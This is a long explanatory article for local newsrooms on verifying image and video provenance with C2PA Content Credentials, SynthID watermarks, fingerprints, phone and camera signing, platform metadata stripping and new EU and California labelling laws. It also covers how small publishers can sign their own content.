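Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Eight days later it confirmed a fault in the new function, and it soon suspended the service. Adam Horshack, a photographer, had found that the camera could be made to sign a picture it hadn't taken. He first did this with a photograph from another camera that had no certificate, and later got a valid signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

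The signature on the pug picture was mathematically valid, and nobody had changed the file after signing, but the camera had signed a false statement about where the picture came from. Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the camera and that pictures already signed with them could no longer serve as proof of provenance, so photographers who had used the function honestly lost their evidence too.

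The fake still passed validation after Nikon revoked the certificates, because the available validators didn't check for revocation by default. A reporter who uploaded the pug image that month could therefore have seen a valid result. When Horshack forced the check, his fakes failed. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

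It is unclear whether Nikon has resumed the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists the changes in an October update for the camera, and none concerns Content Credentials.

Young and colleagues consider this a general weakness of signing on devices, because the owner of a camera or computer can tamper with it, whereas a company that signs files in its own data centre controls the whole process. They conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence records unless it has secure hardware to protect the signing. Phones are easier to secure than desktop computers, because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has bypassed the system's protections.

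Microsoft has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it helped found C2PA and sells data-centre services, but the Nikon case supports the conclusion. It is also inconvenient for local newsrooms, which mostly need to verify pictures that somebody took in the street, because signing in a data centre works best for pictures that an AI service makes there.

### How watermarks and fingerprints recover a lost record

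A manifest is easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy it and many platforms remove it. A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot or an upload to one of those platforms.

To add a simple watermark, software could secretly assign +1 or −1 to each pixel at random, then make the +1 pixels one step brighter and the −1 pixels one step darker on a scale of 256 steps, a change too small to notice. To find the watermark, a decoder takes each pixel's difference from the picture's average brightness, multiplies it by that pixel's secret +1 or −1, and averages the results. The average is close to 1 in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the positive and negative results nearly cancel out.

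Chance also moves this average. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the average over N pixels will typically be off by

50 / √N

For a million pixels, the typical error is only 0.05, so a result of 1 clearly indicates a watermark. If someone crops the picture to 10,000 pixels, the typical error rises to 0.5 and the watermark is much harder to detect, even if the decoder can still line up the pattern. With a cut-off of 1.5, the decoder would wrongly find a watermark in about one unmarked picture in 740 and miss about 84% of the marked crops. With a cut-off of 1, it would catch half of the marked crops but wrongly flag one unmarked picture in 44.

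Commercial watermarks are more sophisticated and survive cropping better. But they still rely on statistics, and IPTC warns that all current methods produce false positives and false negatives. Forgers can also attack them. Researchers have removed watermarks with little visible damage, and Young and colleagues say that copying one onto another picture is difficult but possible.

A fingerprint, unlike a watermark, doesn't alter the picture. Software computes it as a "soft" hash, which changes little when the picture changes little. One simple method shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid and records a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each of the others. A compressed copy might differ from the original in two or three of the 64 digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about half of them. Different pictures sometimes match by accident, and changing a badge on a uniform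 might leave all 64 digits unchanged, so a person should compare the pictures before relying on a match.

So that a lost manifest can be recovered, a company stores a copy in an online database, indexed by the watermark's number or the fingerprint. If a messaging app has only removed the manifest, the validator can find the stored copy, and the picture's hash will still match it. If the app has also compressed the picture, the hash won't match. The reporter then has the manifest of an earlier version and, if the database includes a thumbnail, can check by eye what has changed.

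### SynthID and two pictures of Mitch McConnell

Google adds SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to its AI-generated images. OpenAI began adding the watermark to images on 19 May 2026, alongside C2PA records, and extended it to audio on 31 July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

Reporters can check for these marks without special software. OpenAI has a public web page that checks images, audio files and PDFs for both kinds of signal, but it detects only those from OpenAI's own tools. For Google's images, PolitiFact suggests uploading the picture to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and asking whether it contains SynthID. The question should name SynthID, because asking whether a picture looks fake may produce only a guess.

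In July 2026 the SynthID watermark exposed a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell, who had gone into hospital in mid-June and hardly appeared in public afterwards. On 7 July an account on X posted a picture that seemed to show him on life support. The fact-checking site Snopes found SynthID in a picture of him covered in tubes in a hospital bed, which had gone viral on Reddit and X. The watermark had survived repeated screenshots, according to TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

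In *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, Payne (2026) used OpenAI's checker to establish that the picture came from OpenAI's tools, although the headlines credited Google. OpenAI had adopted the SynthID watermark only seven weeks before the post, so the same fake made in April would not have carried it. Payne also pointed to tangled tubing and waxy skin, which would have been much weaker evidence on their own.

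Five days after that post, McConnell's office released a real photograph of him with his wife in a rehabilitation facility. Many people online called it AI-generated or said it dated from 2023. McCullough (2026) reports in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* that PolitiFact ran the photograph through OpenAI's and Google's checkers, which found nothing.

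That couldn't rule out a fake, since one made with another company's tool would have given the same result. PolitiFact therefore asked two forensic experts, who found no sign of AI. The best evidence of the date was the newspaper in McConnell's hand, which matched that day's Washington Post sports page.

Watermarks can expose fakes made by people who use a participating company's tool and don't try to hide that they used it. Many hoaxers fit that description, and Snopes uses SynthID in practically all its stories about fake images but advises against relying on it alone. A forger who plans ahead can choose an open-source generator that adds no watermark.

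### How often do the methods give a confident answer?

Young and colleagues listed 60 possible combinations of results when a company uses manifests, watermarks and fingerprints together, allowing for errors and attacks. Only 20 gave high confidence that a file was the one the company had signed and that its record was unchanged.

All 20 depended on either a manifest in the file that passed every check or a watermark that led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. A fingerprint match alone was not enough for any of them.

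The study counted combinations, not files, and assumed that a secure online service had created and signed each item, so its result doesn't mean that a third of the files a newsroom receives will get a confident answer. The study also says that most files will have nothing to find until more tools adopt C2PA.

The study recommends that public validators display only high-confidence results, so that people don't read too much into weak ones, and that forensic investigators have access to the rest. It also says journalists could use weaker signals alongside other checks. This is sensible for a large verification desk, but a local reporter on deadline could easily mistake a possible match for a definite one.

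### What can a reporter infer from the result?

A check can produce four main results, and more than one can apply to the same file. For example, a file may have no record but still contain a watermark.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record | The file hasn't changed since the listed tool or publisher signed it | Whether the signed statements and the caption are true |
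| Broken record | The file changed after signing, or the validator doesn't accept the signature | What changed, who changed it and whether it matters |
| No record | Almost nothing | Whether the file is real, edited or synthetic |
| Watermark found | A tool that uses this watermark probably made or altered the file | How much of the picture is AI-made |

When a file's Content Credentials fail validation, the reason the validator gives matters. A mismatched hash means the file has changed since it was signed, perhaps only because someone resized it. An unknown or expired certificate is a problem with the signer, and the picture may be untouched. In both cases the reporter should ask the sender for the original file. A revoked certificate is more serious, because someone may have misused the camera or program that signed the picture.

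A missing record is hardly any evidence of a fake, as some invented figures can show. Suppose 4% of the pictures a newsroom receives are AI fakes, and records survive in 10% of the fakes and 2% of the real pictures. The chance that a picture without a record is fake is then

(0.04 × 0.90) / (0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.98) ≈ 3.7%

which is almost the same as before the check. In this example, a missing record even makes a fake slightly less likely, because AI companies label their output more often than phones sign photographs.

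IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to suggest that content may be untrustworthy. That could work for pictures from large publishers, but it would be unfair to a witness with an old phone. The World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of C2PA data can already count against a file, and Young and colleagues worry that people will dismiss genuine pictures that lack it.

A watermark is stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove that the whole scene is invented. Full Fact's *Fake pictures of Katie Hopkins in hospital shared online* notes that SynthID appears in pictures altered with Google's tools as well as those made from scratch. Young and colleagues describe how someone could exploit this by making a trivial AI edit to a genuine but embarrassing photograph, then citing the watermark as proof that it is fake. A reporter can guard against this by looking for an earlier version,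 either in the C2PA record or with a reverse image search.

A missing watermark doesn't prove that a file was made without AI, even when the company that adds the watermark does the checking. OpenAI says its checker might find nothing in a file made with its own tools if, for example, the file was heavily compressed, the audio clip is too short, or the file was made before the company began adding the signals.

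Even the best result, a valid record from a secure camera, authenticates only the picture, not the caption. The sender may still have named the wrong street for the burst water main or blamed the wrong contractor for the damage. The water company or someone who lives nearby can confirm those details.

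## Does provenance data survive until a local newsroom receives the file?

Provenance data usually doesn't survive, and often the file never had any. Suppose a woman films a warehouse fire on her phone, trims the clip and posts it on Facebook. A neighbour saves the post and sends it over WhatsApp to a reporter, who emails it to the news desk. Most phones would not have signed the clip. If hers did, Facebook or WhatsApp has very likely removed the provenance data.

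Signed pictures are still rare online. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports an ongoing automated check of images, which by July 2026 had found a manifest in 15 of 6,845, or 0.22%. This doesn't measure what people send to newsrooms, since published pictures have also been through a publisher's systems.

### Which phones sign ordinary pictures?

Google's Pixel 10, announced in 2025, was the first range of phones to sign every photograph taken with its own camera app. Lynch and Hanna explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (2025) that the phone uses each signing key for only one picture, so nobody can link two pictures to the same owner by comparing keys. The phone also keeps a secure clock, which lets it timestamp a picture without a phone signal. In May 2026 Google said that the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 would soon sign video too, according to TechSpot's *Google is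 making AI images easier to create* (2026).

Samsung sells far more phones than Google, but its Galaxy S25 adds a Content Credentials record only when the owner edits a picture with AI. PetaPixel's *Samsung's Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It's AI's Fault* (2025) criticises this as the reverse of the system's original purpose. PhoneArena reports that Samsung has since extended its records of AI edits to older phones. If the woman at the fire has a Galaxy S25, her photograph will have a record only if she edits it with AI, for example to remove a lamppost.

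Google Photos, which people use on many makes of phone, does something similar. According to Google's help pages, the app adds a record to an unsigned picture when the user saves an AI edit. For an ordinary crop, the app adds to a record only if the picture already had one. Lynch and Hanna themselves warn that marking only AI content leads people to wrongly assume everything unmarked is real.

Apple's system, Reference Image, arrived in September 2026 and doesn't use C2PA. It works only on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and the owner has to switch it on before taking the picture. The sensor signs the raw data before any other part of the phone can alter it. Apple calls the result a digital negative. If the owner later "develops" it, Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the data into a viewable image and sign that image.

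The timestamps may be the most useful part for a newsroom. Apple (2026) explains that the phone collects a signed time from Apple's servers every 15 minutes on average, and another after taking a picture. If the last signed time before a picture was 7:10 p.m. and the next was 7:22 p.m., the owner took it within those 12 minutes. An old flood photograph captioned with tonight's date would fail that test. A phone without a signal would give a wider range.

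But someone could photograph a screen showing the old flood. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection soon after the launch. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, notes that Apple checks the raw data for signs of fraud but hasn't said whether it looks for pictures of screens. Gregory, who heads WITNESS and whom Apple briefed before the launch, still considers the design the most reliable he has seen for showing that a photograph is of something real.

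At launch, the feature was also unavailable in China, and people in the European Union could develop and view reference images but not take them, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). A German local paper could therefore check a reference image from an American tourist but couldn't expect one from a reader in its own town. Apple describes the feature as a way of taking photographs, so it may not help with video, which makes up much of what eyewitnesses send.

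Probably only a small share of the phones in use sign ordinary pictures, though nobody seems to have counted. The Pixel has a minor share of the market, Apple's feature is only on two expensive new models, and people keep their phones for years.

### Which AI tools mark what they make?

AI companies have been quicker to mark their output than phone makers have been to sign photographs. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all add Content Credentials to AI-generated content, according to IPTC. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia also use the SynthID watermark, and Kakao and ElevenLabs announced in May that they would too.

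Meta AI instead labels its pictures as AI-made in Digital Source Type, a standard field in ordinary photo metadata. This field has no digital signature, so it is easy to change or delete.

One company's products can also differ in whether they label AI-generated video. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found that when OpenAI released its Sora video app in 2025, clips from the app had both a visible logo and Content Credentials, but the version for software developers added neither. A forger who paid for developer access would have had an unmarked video from the start.

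Open-weight models are the largest gap. Their makers publish the trained model, so anyone can run it on their own computer. Even if the maker's software adds a watermark, the user can usually delete that step and generate unmarked pictures.

People can also remove provenance data by accident. The Decoder found that the download button on Sora's website kept a video's credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without any. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that cropping an AI video, or saving it to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere, was enough to strip the metadata. A reporter who receives such a copy can't tell whether the data was removed by accident or on purpose.

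### What platforms and messaging apps do to the file

In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora and confirmed that its Content Credentials named OpenAI and said that AI had made it. The Post then uploaded the video to eight major social platforms, using their default settings. All eight removed the Content Credentials. Only YouTube labelled the video, and viewers had to click on the description to find the words "Altered or synthetic content".

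This result comes from one clip, and platforms have changed since. But ignorance of the standard is unlikely to explain it, because Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee. TikTok joined the committee in July 2026, according to C2PA (2026).

A platform can also show a record to its users and still remove it from the file. LinkedIn displays a "cr" pin on pictures and videos uploaded with valid Content Credentials, and users can open it to see who signed the file and how it was made. But the Post's clip lost its record on LinkedIn, as it did everywhere else. A reporter who sees the pin should read the record there and take a screenshot of it, because a copy saved from the page may not include the record.

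Some platforms read the provenance record but don't show it to users. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data, sometimes only for internal purposes.

Evidence on messaging apps is much weaker. GoWin Tools, an anonymous file-utility site, reports that WhatsApp re-encodes photos sent the normal way and strips all their metadata. It also found that X strips standard camera metadata, including location, even from uploads at original quality. On WhatsApp, sending a picture as a document rather than a photo ordinarily delivers the file unchanged. An editor can test this in five minutes by sending a signed picture from one phone to another both ways and checking the received files in a validator.

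Email is usually the safest of the common routes, because an attachment normally arrives byte for byte as the sender attached it. But some mail apps offer to shrink pictures first, and a sender who accepts will break the match between the picture and its provenance record. Sharing within Google Photos also keeps the record, but the web version doesn't display it, so a reporter who checks there on a desktop computer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the picture was never signed.

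### Do platforms label AI pictures correctly?

Platforms can use a provenance record to label a post before the record is lost, but they often leave AI content unlabelled. Indicator has tested platforms' labelling twice. In the autumn of 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. The platforms labelled 169, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

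Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that every platform except Instagram had improved. In its comments on the audit, IPTC (2026) attributes the remaining failures to fairly mundane causes.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What the platform seemed to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Content Credentials, but not the Digital Source Type field that Meta AI uses |
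| Pinterest | 67% | Both, but it missed Google's more complex version of Content Credentials |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's marks, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Content Credentials in some files, but not Meta's marks |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Digital Source Type, but not Content Credentials |

LinkedIn missed everything from Meta, and Pinterest missed everything from Google. If Indicator used about the same number of files from each of the three companies, missing one company's files would leave each platform with about two thirds labeled, which fits the results. These were also easy cases, because Indicator hadn't tried to hide anything and all three companies say they mark their output. A platform that can't label a marked picture from a major company is unlikely to do better with an unmarked one.

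Instagram has announced several changes since that audit. In May, Google said it was working with Meta so that Instagram would recognise and label photos and videos from the Pixel's camera app, according to jetstream.blog. The label could help a reporter, because it would be a sign that whoever posted the picture may still have a signed original.

But by September users were complaining about Instagram's AI labels. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) describes reports that the label appeared on real photographs after people removed the background with the design program Canva, while AI-generated pictures went unlabelled. A local business that edited a photo of its shopfront could have it labelled as AI.

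On 2 December 2026, Instagram and Facebook tightened their rules. Users must label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, though cartoons and minor edits are exempt. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the platforms will stop recommending posts that break this rule, and that accounts that repeatedly break it will also lose recommendations. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) points out that Instagram already required such labels, so the change is mainly in enforcement, and that the company concedes its systems will sometimes be wrong.

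It is too early to know whether the new policy works. Even if it does, it will be of limited help to newsrooms, because people can still send reporters posts that Instagram has stopped recommending.

### Why do platforms remove metadata?

Privacy is the best reason to strip metadata from a file. Someone who posts a photo of her dog may not want the coordinates stored in the file to reveal her address to strangers. A witness who films federal agents has more to fear. Schellmann and colleagues also warn that authoritarian governments could use C2PA manifests to track reporters.

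Platforms also shrink files to make pages load faster and save storage. According to IPTC, C2PA's designers deliberately made its records removable because many programs legitimately strip metadata, and permanent records might cause compatibility problems and take control away from users.

Journalists who check pictures have long asked platforms to leave the metadata attached. Schellmann and colleagues write that the social media companies on C2PA's steering committee have chosen to remove it. Privacy concerns don't fully justify this choice, because a platform could delete the location coordinates and keep the name of the tool that made the file. Naming OpenAI's software as the source of a video, for example, doesn't reveal where anyone lives.

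File size is a weak excuse too, because a manifest is usually tiny next to a video. Compression is more difficult because it breaks the hash match. But the platform could sign the compressed copy and include the earlier manifest as an ingredient, as Photoshop does after an edit. Brendan Quinn, managing director of IPTC, which promotes the standard, told Indicator that platforms could adopt it "tomorrow" if they made it a priority. That is probably too optimistic for companies that handle billions of uploads, but none of the obstacles looks fundamental.

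For its 2025 article *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, PetaPixel asked every camera manufacturer why it hadn't gone further with Content Credentials. Manufacturers said they were waiting for news publishers to use the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras. Both sides have made progress since then, but a local paper still has little reason to build a routine around records it almost never receives.

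### What will the new laws change?

Legislators in the European Union and California have written rules for marking AI content, and both have since moved some of the dates, so an editor who needs to rely on a rule should check its current text.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark synthetic images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that they did so. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, but negotiators agreed in May 2026 to give generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

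A voluntary code of practice is meant to show companies how to comply. The Commission's first draft, published in December 2025, combined signed metadata with a watermark because a file can lose either one.

For newsrooms, the main effect should be that more fakes from mainstream tools arrive with a watermark that a reporter can look for. Article 50 doesn't require a platform to keep the record in a file that somebody uploads, so a signed photograph of a fire could lose its manifest in Dortmund just as it does now. (China has gone further in one respect. Since September 2025 it has required platforms to review and label AI content themselves.)

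California's SB 942 resembles the European marking rule. It requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate and to give the public a free tool to check for it. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a second law, AB 853, postponed it to 2 August 2026.

AB 853 could matter much more to a local newsroom because it also covers platforms and cameras. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check uploads for standard provenance data, let users inspect it, and not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. (The Washington Post reported that the platform rules would start a year earlier.) Under the law, large platforms include social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. From 2028, makers of new phones and cameras for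 sale in California must let owners include a provenance record in what they capture.

If platforms comply fully, the clip of the warehouse fire could reach the news desk with its provenance record intact, even after the neighbour had copied it from Facebook. But the words "knowingly" and "technically feasible" are open to interpretation, and a company could argue that compression makes it impossible to preserve the record. David Evan Harris, who helped write SB 942, told Indicator its March results show that nobody can take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the results support him.

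Neither law does much to stop a determined forger. The European marking rule covers open-source generators, and from 2027 California will bar hosting sites from knowingly offering generators that add no disclosure, but someone who already has an open-weight model on a home computer can still switch the marking off. The laws also don't affect the millions of phones already in use, which will keep taking unsigned pictures until their owners replace them. Nor do they prohibit publishing a real photograph with the wrong town in the caption.

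### Asking for the original file

A reporter can avoid most losses in transit by asking the person who filmed the event for the original. The request should be specific, because many people think a screenshot or a forwarded message is the original. The reporter could ask for the unedited file straight from the phone that recorded it, sent as an email attachment or through an upload link.

An upload link is especially useful for video, because a minute of high-quality phone footage can exceed 100 megabytes and many email services refuse attachments above about 25. Someone whose email bounces is likely to send the clip through a messaging app instead, which may compress it. A shared folder on an ordinary cloud storage service avoids this at little or no cost.

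Some invented figures show how much asking can achieve. Let s be the share of files that come from a device that signs them, and k the share that reach the newsroom as originals. The share that arrive with a usable record is then

s × k

If s is 5% and k is 10%, the share is 0.5%, or two or three of the 500 files a station might receive in a year. If the station asks every sender for the original and half of them supply it, the share rises to 2.5%, or about 12 files. It can't rise above 5% until more people own phones that sign files.

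Most originals will therefore have no signed record. They are still worth requesting because they may contain ordinary metadata that a platform would have deleted, and detectors work better on uncompressed files. If the sender has an iPhone 18 Pro, the reporter can also ask whether a reference image exists, though few witnesses to a sudden event such as a car chase will think to switch to the required camera mode first. Viewing one requires a device with Apple's current software, which an older newsroom computer may not run.

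A request for the original file often fails. The neighbour who sent the fire video doesn't have the original and may not know who does. The woman who filmed it may have deleted it to free up space, or kept only the trimmed version. She may also be afraid to share it. The file could reveal her home address, so the reporter should tell her what it may contain and who in the newsroom will see it. On a breaking story, a reply may come long after the deadline.

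A sender's refusal to provide the original file isn't evidence that the image is fake. Even an original with a valid provenance record doesn't prove that the scene was real. Someone who uses a Pixel 10 to photograph an AI-generated fire on a good screen will get an authentic photograph with a valid record, and can send that original to the reporter.

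## Can a local newsroom sign its own pictures and video?

A local newsroom can sign what it publishes, and the certificate may cost only a few hundred euros a year. Keeping the signature intact through the newsroom's publishing software is harder, and few readers would see the result.

A signature lets other people check the newsroom's files. IPTC gives publishers three reasons to sign: to show whether anyone has changed a file since publication, to name the publisher, and to attach details such as the caption, credit and terms of use. Suppose a weekly publishes a photograph of a flooded street, and a year later someone reposts it as a picture of a new flood. Anyone who has the signed file can read the paper's caption and date.

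### Would a signature have exposed the forged newscasts?

The clip that imitated Cleveland 19 in October began with real footage. If the station had signed its newscast, the forgers could have deleted the signature, leaving the clip unsigned like almost every other video on X. The missing signature would have made viewers suspicious only if they expected Cleveland 19 clips to have one and knew how to look for it.

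How much a missing signature reveals depends on how many genuine clips still have theirs. Suppose a station signs everything it publishes, and a share k of its genuine clips in circulation keep the signature. If a viewer starts out thinking that a clip is equally likely to be real or forged, the chance that an unsigned clip is a forgery is

1 / (2 − k)

If 5% of genuine clips keep their signatures, the chance is about 51%, so the viewer has learned almost nothing. If 95% keep them, the chance is about 95%. Social platforms remove most records, so the true share is probably much closer to 5%.

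Even if a signature survived, most viewers wouldn't see it. IPTC acknowledges that people normally see Content Credentials only if they install a browser plug-in, visit one of the few sites that display them, or load the file into a validator.

A signature adds little on the station's own website, because viewers already know whose site they are on. According to IPTC's *How can a media organisation implement Media Provenance and C2PA?*, the BBC reasoned this way in its first trial and didn't offer readers a way to check signatures in the browser. A signature is more useful on a file that leaves the site with its record intact. If a mayor dismisses a genuine interview as AI-made, the station can email the signed file to other newsrooms, which can confirm that nobody has altered it since the station signed it. They would still have to trust that the station edited it fairly.

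A forger could also sign a fake with some other certificate. IPTC's free validator would still show the file's details, but with a message that the signer is not on IPTC's list of publishers, according to IPTC's *Origin Verify verification tool*. A reporter who looks only for a valid signature could miss that message.

### The steps and what they cost

IPTC's advice has changed quickly. Its 2025 guide, *Start signing your news content using C2PA in 5 steps*, recommended a certificate costing about €200–300 and free signing software, including a plug-in for WordPress, which many small sites use. The guide doesn't cover C2PA's conformance programme, so a newsroom that followed it today might produce signatures that some validators don't accept.

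In July 2026, IPTC advised newsrooms to start by choosing a signing tool. A newsroom can put its own software through the conformance programme, which few small newsrooms could manage, or buy an approved product. IPTC listed seven products that can connect to a newsroom's systems. As far as it knew, only one of them, the Trufo Provenance Platform, had built-in support for the separate publisher's signature that IPTC recommends.

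IPTC has also been planning its own simple tool that would let publishers sign pictures and video when they publish them. It presented the plan at a summit in Toronto in April 2026, but the tool wasn't on the July list. The tool could help small newsrooms more than any of the seven commercial products, depending on its price and how much technical work it requires.

Next, the newsroom buys a certificate in its own name. IPTC says this costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, depending on the certificate authority. Under the policy that IPTC (2026) updated on 2 November, the eligible authorities are DigiCert, D-Trust, GlobalSign, SSL.com and Trufo. They have to check that the organisation is real and registered, and that the applicant is acting on its behalf.

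The newsroom then applies to join the Verified News Publishers List. IPTC asks applicants to declare that they produce news about current events, and that news makes up at least 5% of their weekly articles, images, or minutes of audio and video. The form sets no minimum size, so almost any weekly would qualify. Every application needs IPTC's approval, but IPTC doesn't judge quality or truth, so a political group's imitation local paper might also try to join.

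Finally, the newsroom has to sign its files as it publishes them and keep its own systems from removing the record. The systems that usually remove it are the content management system (CMS), in which staff prepare pages, and the content delivery network, a set of servers that sends copies of pictures to readers. Both often resize pictures, which breaks the hash match. IPTC therefore advises publishers to sign every size of a picture and says they can set most delivery networks to preserve metadata.

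The Canadian public broadcaster CBC used a simpler workaround, adding an instruction to the web addresses of its signed pictures so that the delivery network wouldn't resize them. In its first trial, which covered only a few stories, the BBC sent the files to readers unaltered. A small site could copy either method for an occasional important picture, but full-size files on every page would load slowly on a phone.

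IPTC says most of the cost is the work of connecting the signing tool to the newsroom's systems, but doesn't estimate it. Papers that use the same publishing system could share this cost. If the work costs I, a certificate costs c, and N papers take part, each paper pays

I/N + c

in the first year, plus any subscription to the tool. Suppose I is €20,000, an invented figure, and c is €300. One paper on its own would pay €20,300, while each of 50 papers would pay €700.

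The 50 papers couldn't share a certificate. IPTC won't list a certificate that a vendor uses to sign for several organisations, because that would make all the vendor's customers verified publishers. An association of independent weeklies would need one certificate per member. A chain that publishes all its papers through a single company might need only one, but its signature might then name the chain instead of the paper readers know.

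A newsroom doesn't need a special camera to sign media at publication. Most cameras that can sign a picture when they take it are expensive professional models, such as Canon's EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II and Sony's Alpha 9 III. The Pixel 10 phone has a similar function.

### How vendors broke one newsroom's chain

Software that a newsroom buys may remove provenance records the newsroom wants to keep. Schellmann and colleagues describe an unnamed news organisation, one of the pioneers of C2PA, that buys its programs for importing, editing, archiving and publishing photographs. The import program stripped the photographs' manifests, and the organisation had to persuade the vendor to fix the program.

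The company that supplied the archive then moved its product to the cloud. Staff thought the new version was stripping manifests too, and had to test it to find out that it wasn't. Any later update could cause the same worry. The CMS still didn't support C2PA when Schellmann and colleagues wrote, so the manifests stayed intact inside the organisation but were lost before readers could see them.

This is only one case, and a small website with one simple publishing system might have fewer places where a record can break. But a weekly that pays a small monthly fee would have much less influence over its vendors than a national organisation, and would probably have to wait for bigger customers to ask for product changes.

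Some vendors are adding support without such pressure. blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026) reports that Fotoware, a Norwegian company that sells software for storing and organising media files, added C2PA support in September. IPTC says Camera Bits, which makes the picture-sorting program Photo Mechanic, has also added C2PA or is working on it. Local newsrooms will probably get the technology through updates like these, but updating the archive won't help if the CMS later strips the C2PA record.

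### Who signs now?

No small local newsroom appears among the members that IPTC names on its page about the Verified News Publishers List. IPTC names eight organisations:

- the BBC
- CBC/Radio-Canada
- Westdeutscher Rundfunk (WDR)
- Deutsche Welle
- Agence France-Presse
- France Télévisions
- the Norwegian news agency NTB
- the Irish broadcaster RTÉ

WDR, a public broadcaster for a German state of about 18 million people, is the only regional organisation on the list. IPTC says more publishers are getting certificates, so the list may have grown. Listed organisations don't necessarily sign everything they publish, since the BBC and CBC joined as trial participants.

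France Télévisions signs its news every day, and IPTC calls it the first news provider in the world to do so routinely. The broadcaster posts its latest signed 1 p.m. and 8 p.m. programmes on a special page of its franceinfo website. Each programme is a single video file, so there is no need to sign many sizes of the same picture. A local station could try this with its evening newscast if its website can deliver a video file without altering it.

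Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, has launched a test version of its own signing system. Suspilne says SSL.com gave it the certificates for free. A wartime national broadcaster brings a certificate company much more publicity than a county weekly would, so small papers may not get the same offer. At a Tokyo summit in October, a Japanese broadcaster revealed that it had been using C2PA in production for a year (IPTC, 2026).

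The closest thing to a shared scheme is Norway's Project Reynir, in which newsrooms, technology companies and researchers work together. Media Cluster Norway's *Project Reynir Shapes the Global Conversation on Media Provenance* presents this as a model the rest of the world is looking for, but Media Cluster Norway helps run the project. IPTC's rules would allow small papers to share a signing service while each keeps its own certificate, but nobody seems to have set this up.

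IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), an automated monthly check of major news sites, found C2PA data in 0.54% of 7,350 pictures on 1 November, or about 40 pictures. They came from a sample of 477 sites in 122 countries. Metawatch checks only the main picture in up to 20 recent articles from each site, according to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), so it misses signed video such as France Télévisions' newscasts. It also covers few small local papers.

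Of the 15 manifests IPTC found in July, OpenAI had signed six, IPTC's own website four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No news organisation was among the signers, although Metawatch doesn't yet read some of the details that publishers can add separately, so it could have missed a few. The July records mostly show which software people had used to make or edit pictures.

Publishers also remove, or never add, much simpler information. In November, Metawatch found no IPTC photo metadata, such as a credit or caption inside the file, on 377 of the 477 sites. A publisher can fix this. None of the Chicago Tribune's sampled pictures had the metadata between June and August, but 47% did in September, with captions, creators and credits all appearing together. Over those four months, though, metadata appeared in the pictures of nine publishers that previously had none and disappeared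 from those of 18 others.

### Protecting the person who took the picture

The place and time in a provenance record could identify a nurse who filmed conditions in her hospital. Masnick (2026) retells a WITNESS scenario in which a documentary maker wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her production software supports C2PA, and she gave it her name, email address and country when she installed it. She used no AI, but a record in the file might still reveal who she is.

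IPTC's remedy is "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher replaces all earlier records with a new one at publication. Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly of the picture agency Getty Images, describes the underlying problem in IPTC's FAQ: "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." He suggests that the source prove their identity privately to a newsroom, which then publicly signs the picture.

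This arrangement suits a local paper whose editor knows the source, but readers have to take the paper's word for where the picture came from. Schellmann and colleagues ask whether audiences will believe in a chain of custody they can't inspect. They probably will if they already trust the paper, but then the signature adds little trust.

Signing afresh also helps people whose devices don't record provenance, including some photographers sent into dangerous places and many freelancers and readers with ordinary phones. If a site displayed camera records wherever they existed, these people's pictures would look less reliable than the rest. With a fresh signature, every picture carries the same publisher's name. An editor should still explain in the caption how the paper checked a reader's photograph, because the signature doesn't distinguish it from a staff photographer's.

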